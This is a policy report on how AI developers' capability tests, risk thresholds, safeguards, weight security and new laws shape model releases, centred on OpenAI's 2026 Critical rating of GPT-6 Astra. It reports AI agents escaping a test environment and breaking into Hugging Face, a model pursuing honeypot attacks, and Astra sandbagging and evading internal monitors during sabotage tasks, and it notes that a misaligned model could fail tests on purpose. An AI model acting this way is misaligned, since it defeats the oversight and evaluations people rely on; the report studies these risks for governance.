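Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned about open-weight models. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10 percent over the model before, the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes AI models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that moves with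 each new model as a slippery slope for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. An AI company that compares itself with a careless rival is using a lower standard.

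Nearly every strong model now looks dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, so a baseline fixed in the past is little help in judging what one more release would change. A developer could report both a comparison with 2021, to show how far total risk has risen, and a comparison with current models, to show what the new release adds.

Either comparison requires tests of raw capability. If a developer compares its guarded model with a rival's open-weight model whose refusals have been removed, its own model will look less capable simply because it refuses more. Developers who want to estimate marginal risk have good reason to test the available alternatives as thoroughly as the new model, but they seldom do. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with these alternatives.

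### What published results tell attackers

Publishing results could help attackers choose a model. A table like FAR.AI's shows which model scores highest on chemistry and which refuses chemistry questions least often. Test questions, successful prompts and transcripts could help attackers even more. Dombrowski and colleagues released their dangerous questions without answers for this reason.

This is an argument for publishing carefully, and developers can run the tests without publishing everything. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least say whether a model crossed a set threshold. If more detail would be dangerous, the company would give it confidentially to a government institute, which would write a public summary. OpenAI's framework also lets the company redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property.

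Secrecy makes a company's claims harder to check, as with OpenAI's private thresholds for gpt-oss. An attacker could probably learn little from a single overall score that they couldn't learn from a few hours with the model. Companies have a much better case for withholding the methods that produced the score.

### Models that cause harm on their own

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, might cause harm without anyone asking it to. Bowen and colleagues accept that capability tests may reveal little about this danger, particularly if the model deceives its testers.

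The illustrative formula doesn't cover loss of control over AI either, because it counts attempts by people, and a model acting on its own doesn't need a jailbreak or stolen weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a baseline estimate of how often a harm would occur without language models, and notes that no such baseline exists for loss of control.

Raw capability also matters when the concern is that a model might act on its own initiative, because a model can't launch a cyberattack it is unable to carry out. OpenAI's framework lists this inability among the claims a company might use to show that a model is safe despite the risk of misalignment. The others are that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, and that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. Once a model is able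 to carry out an attack, the developer has to rely on those other claims, and tests of how well the model refuses dangerous requests from users don't directly support any of them.

The claim of inability is also the easiest for a misaligned model to fake, since it could fail the tests on purpose.

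## How capability results have changed safeguards, security and releases

When testers can no longer show that a model is unable to cause serious harm, the developer's own safety policy usually determines what happens next. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer has to strengthen the model's guardrails before release. It also has to strengthen security around the weights, often well before release.

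### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI's 2023 framework based security requirements on a model's risk score before mitigations, and release decisions on its score after them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with mitigations, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. A model rated "critical" without mitigations and "medium" with them could still be released, but its weights needed the level of protection required for a "critical" model.

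The post-mitigation score was the weak part of this scheme because it didn't measure how well the refusals would withstand a jailbreak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 revision, calls the old method "totally inadequate" for this reason and describes the replacement as more sensible.

The April 2025 version rates capability and guardrails separately and has only two levels. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. What OpenAI then has to do depends on the domain:

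| Domain | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Stronger security | The same halt |

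OpenAI explained that cybersecurity carries an extra duty because a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

For a model rated High or above, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen and matches each to a safeguard, with evidence of how well it works. The company can claim that malicious users can't get the help they want, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. Better guardrails don't change the capability rating, but a higher rating means OpenAI has to prove more in the report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and then OpenAI's leaders decide.

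Anthropic's policy used to be similar, with a promise to hold back if the required safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, the company replaced it with a version built around Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The new version drops the promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards are missing, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Capability results still matter under this policy, but they no longer automatically lead to a pause.

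Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework pairs them with recommended security levels for model weights, and for misuse risks the company expects a safety case before general release. The company has also said that whether it adopts the security measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so reaching a threshold may not be enough to trigger them. There is some logic to this, because protecting one company's weights achieves little if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere.

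### Acting before the evidence was conclusive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but said it could no longer do so. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those given a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The protections included classifiers aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the ASL-3 security controls. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

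OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and described how it was expanding tests, safeguards and security.

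Both companies had in effect shifted the burden of proof, so that a model got the stronger protections unless tests could show it didn't need them. This was probably easier in biology, where a narrow classifier inconveniences few legitimate users.

OpenAI then took the same approach to cybersecurity, where it causes much more inconvenience. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on 10 December that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

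### One model sold with two levels of safeguards

By June 2026, Anthropic had a reason for strong protections beyond precaution. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These two statements are compatible, since a model can help an expert team without enabling it to make something new. But "significantly" is a strong word for a result below the threshold, and it leaves outsiders unsure how much more help would have crossed it.

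Anthropic responded by selling the model in two configurations, the restricted Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected customers. Under this arrangement, capability results determine who gets which abilities, whereas earlier they might have determined only whether a model was released. Defenders can use the model at nearly full strength, and everyone else still gets most of its value.

The split does not reduce what a thief would gain from stealing the weights. If both products run on essentially the same weights, security has to match the model's raw capability, even if nearly all customers use only the restricted version. The split also makes the company's vetting of customers part of the defence, and the unauthorised access to the earlier Mythos Preview in April had shown how vetting can fail.

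### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that evaluations of GPT-6 Astra over the previous few days had shown large advances. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and it began the release two days later.

#### The evidence

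Much of the evidence came from the expert tests in which Astra attacked a browser and an operating system. It combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The newer version of ExploitBench used 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

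#### The action

The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls. It held back its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, when new requirements for the training environment were in place.

For the release, OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and harmful actions the model might take on its own initiative. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell by about four fifths. A persistent attacker would still get past the refusals fairly often, so the classifiers and account checks matter a great deal.

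To test Astra's behavior, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added "honeypots", tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems without solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also requires each model of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

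OpenAI limited access to the abilities behind Astra's rating. A small group of testers got access first, and vetted professionals were to get it later through Daybreak Blue. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company admitted these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wanted.

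#### The confidence claimed

OpenAI claimed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for release. It didn't say how likely this was or which attackers the safeguards should withstand.

Some of OpenAI's own findings weaken the claim. Astra hid deliberate underperformance when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI responds that, without such instructions, Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. But monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI added for this release, would be least reliable if Astra were less aligned than the tests suggest.

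### The promised new framework

The Critical rating raised a problem because OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until the company has defined Critical safeguards and security. OpenAI had foreseen this, and wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would change the framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the old version.

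OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November. *Safety*, its list of safety announcements, shows no new framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI posted *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The post covers much of what the August announcement promised, but OpenAI did not publish it as a new version of the framework.

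Whether OpenAI kept to the halt is debatable. It stopped a good deal of work, spent weeks tightening security, and set out on 1 September which dangers the safeguards for a Critical model must address. But smaller training runs had continued after the two-week pause, and the large run restarted before the formal rating. The company also published its requirements for a Critical model in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards good enough, so outsiders could not examine the standard before OpenAI announced that it had met it.

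### Why lead time matters

A developer can train a new classifier within weeks and replace one that fails after release. Strong security for weights can take years to set up, and a company can't recover a copy stolen in the meantime. Weights also need protection as soon as they exist, while most guardrails against misuse aren't needed until customers can use the model. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires High-level security during development and High-level misuse safeguards before release.

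A company that starts building security when a model crosses the threshold has therefore started too late. If test scores rise at a steady rate, a simple calculation gives the score at which work should begin:

starting score = threshold − monthly rise × (months to build + months between tests)

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the company tests every three months. Work on a filter that takes two months to build should start at 45 points, and work on security that takes a year should start at 15, when the model still looks harmless. These numbers are invented. Real scores rise less steadily, which is a reason to start even earlier.

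OpenAI's 2023 framework treated forecasting as a way to gain this kind of lead time. The 2025 version contains less about forecasting. Under it, the company should begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and should test a suitable checkpoint during training if forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could already be dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this version for hardly mentioning forecasting and including no safety buffer to allow for the higher scores that better elicitation might produce. Google DeepMind builds in some of this margin by setting alert levels that a model should reach before the threshold itself.

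OpenAI's public warnings have given little notice so far. The company announced its biology preparations about a month before its first High rating in biology, and its cybersecurity plans about two months before its first High rating in cybersecurity. It began the release 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Some of the work had begun earlier, after the July break-in, and large companies prepare things they don't announce. But the SL5 Task Force's target date for the strongest weight security is still 2028 or 2029.

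When lead time runs out, a developer can only delay or accept more risk. OpenAI chose a series of delays, which it said greatly hindered its frontier research. It could accept them partly because they were short. A company a year behind on security would face far more pressure to decide that its existing protections were sufficient.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers, but none specifies a capability level at which a company must withhold a model.

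#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. The final Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

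The Code comes closest to requiring tests without guardrails. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, which can include fine-tuning, and to match what realistic attackers could manage. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A developer that never made such a version would have none to hand over, but it would still have to draw out the model's abilities to the same standard.

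Signatories set a security goal for the weights that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply mitigations in response, and protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The Act doesn't require them to test a model without its mitigations, so a company could comply using weaker tests as long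 as its framework described them honestly.

The Act lets a developer choose what to promise in its framework, but requires it to follow the framework once published. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Each violation of this state law can cost the developer up to $1 million.

Developers must report a theft of model weights to the state if it results in death or injury. A theft by a foreign intelligence service with no known victim might not qualify. Signatories to the EU Code are supposed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

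#### New York

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required testing that covered how someone might misuse or modify the model, which would have made it hard to avoid testing fine-tuned versions. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

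#### How OpenAI responded

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the California Act and the EU Code. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so regulation has brought part of that subject back into its formal risk assessments.

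OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the halt at Critical is one of these practices and the legal document doesn't repeat it, a state official might have difficulty enforcing the halt.

### Companies as judges of their own models

The developer controls nearly every step from a test result to a release. It sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the scores, decides whether the safeguards suffice, and can revise the policy. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest, but objects that Critical remains "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The institute wants a registry that records which systems have crossed significant thresholds, on what evidence and with what safeguards. Without something like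 this, nobody can say how OpenAI's Critical compares with another company's top level.

#### Vague standards

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the definitions are too vague. The High level in biology, for example, doesn't specify whether a model has to enable nearly all novices or one in ten thousand. The framework also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how sure the company has to be. According to the critique, OpenAI's leaders will probably do whatever they want in the end, and the advisory group and the board are unlikely to object successfully.

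OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claims the opposite, that the revision introduced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework does describe in more detail than before the types of evidence OpenAI would accept, but it doesn't state how much of that evidence is enough, so the critique is right on that narrower point.

#### Revised thresholds

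OpenAI loosened some of its own biology limits when it revised its framework in 2025. In the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat, and High if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. The 2025 version dropped the first condition and applies the second only at the Critical level, for highly dangerous threats.

One of the cybersecurity thresholds became stricter. To meet the first condition for a Critical rating, a model once had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Now it only has to do so in many well-protected critical systems. Astra would have had more trouble meeting the older condition, although the other route to a Critical rating, through new strategies for complete attacks, hardly changed. The record doesn't support the simplest version of the criticism, that companies move a threshold only to get a model past it.

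OpenAI did weaken its commitment to outside checks. In its 2023 framework, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard. According to the critique, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the wording of the 2025 version is weaker but more honest. Under that version, outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI considers this warranted.

#### What the companies answer

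In its first framework, OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and predicted that research would refine them. This is a good reason not to write exact numbers into law too early, but a less convincing reason to let the company that wants to release a model also decide when to refine the thresholds. OpenAI also points to internal checks. A board committee oversees the decisions, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

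More recently, OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. On 30 November 2026, it published an essay, credited to the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that calls for standards shared by all frontier developers. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules, and says its September pause in training and evaluation put it at a real competitive disadvantage. With shared thresholds, a cautious developer would lose less ground to its rivals, and no company could quietly revise the thresholds on its own.

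OpenAI favours basing such thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes little compute, and refusals can't affect the score because the test contains no requests to refuse. Developers would still have to agree on the text, keep it out of their training data, and adjust the results for models that divide text into fragments differently.

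A general measure like this would also miss much of what the domain tests are meant to measure. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers if one developer had filtered weapons-related biology out of its training data or trained its model extensively to find software flaws. OpenAI's proposed criteria for the first threshold concern whether people can still monitor the models, not what a thief or jailbreaker could do with them.
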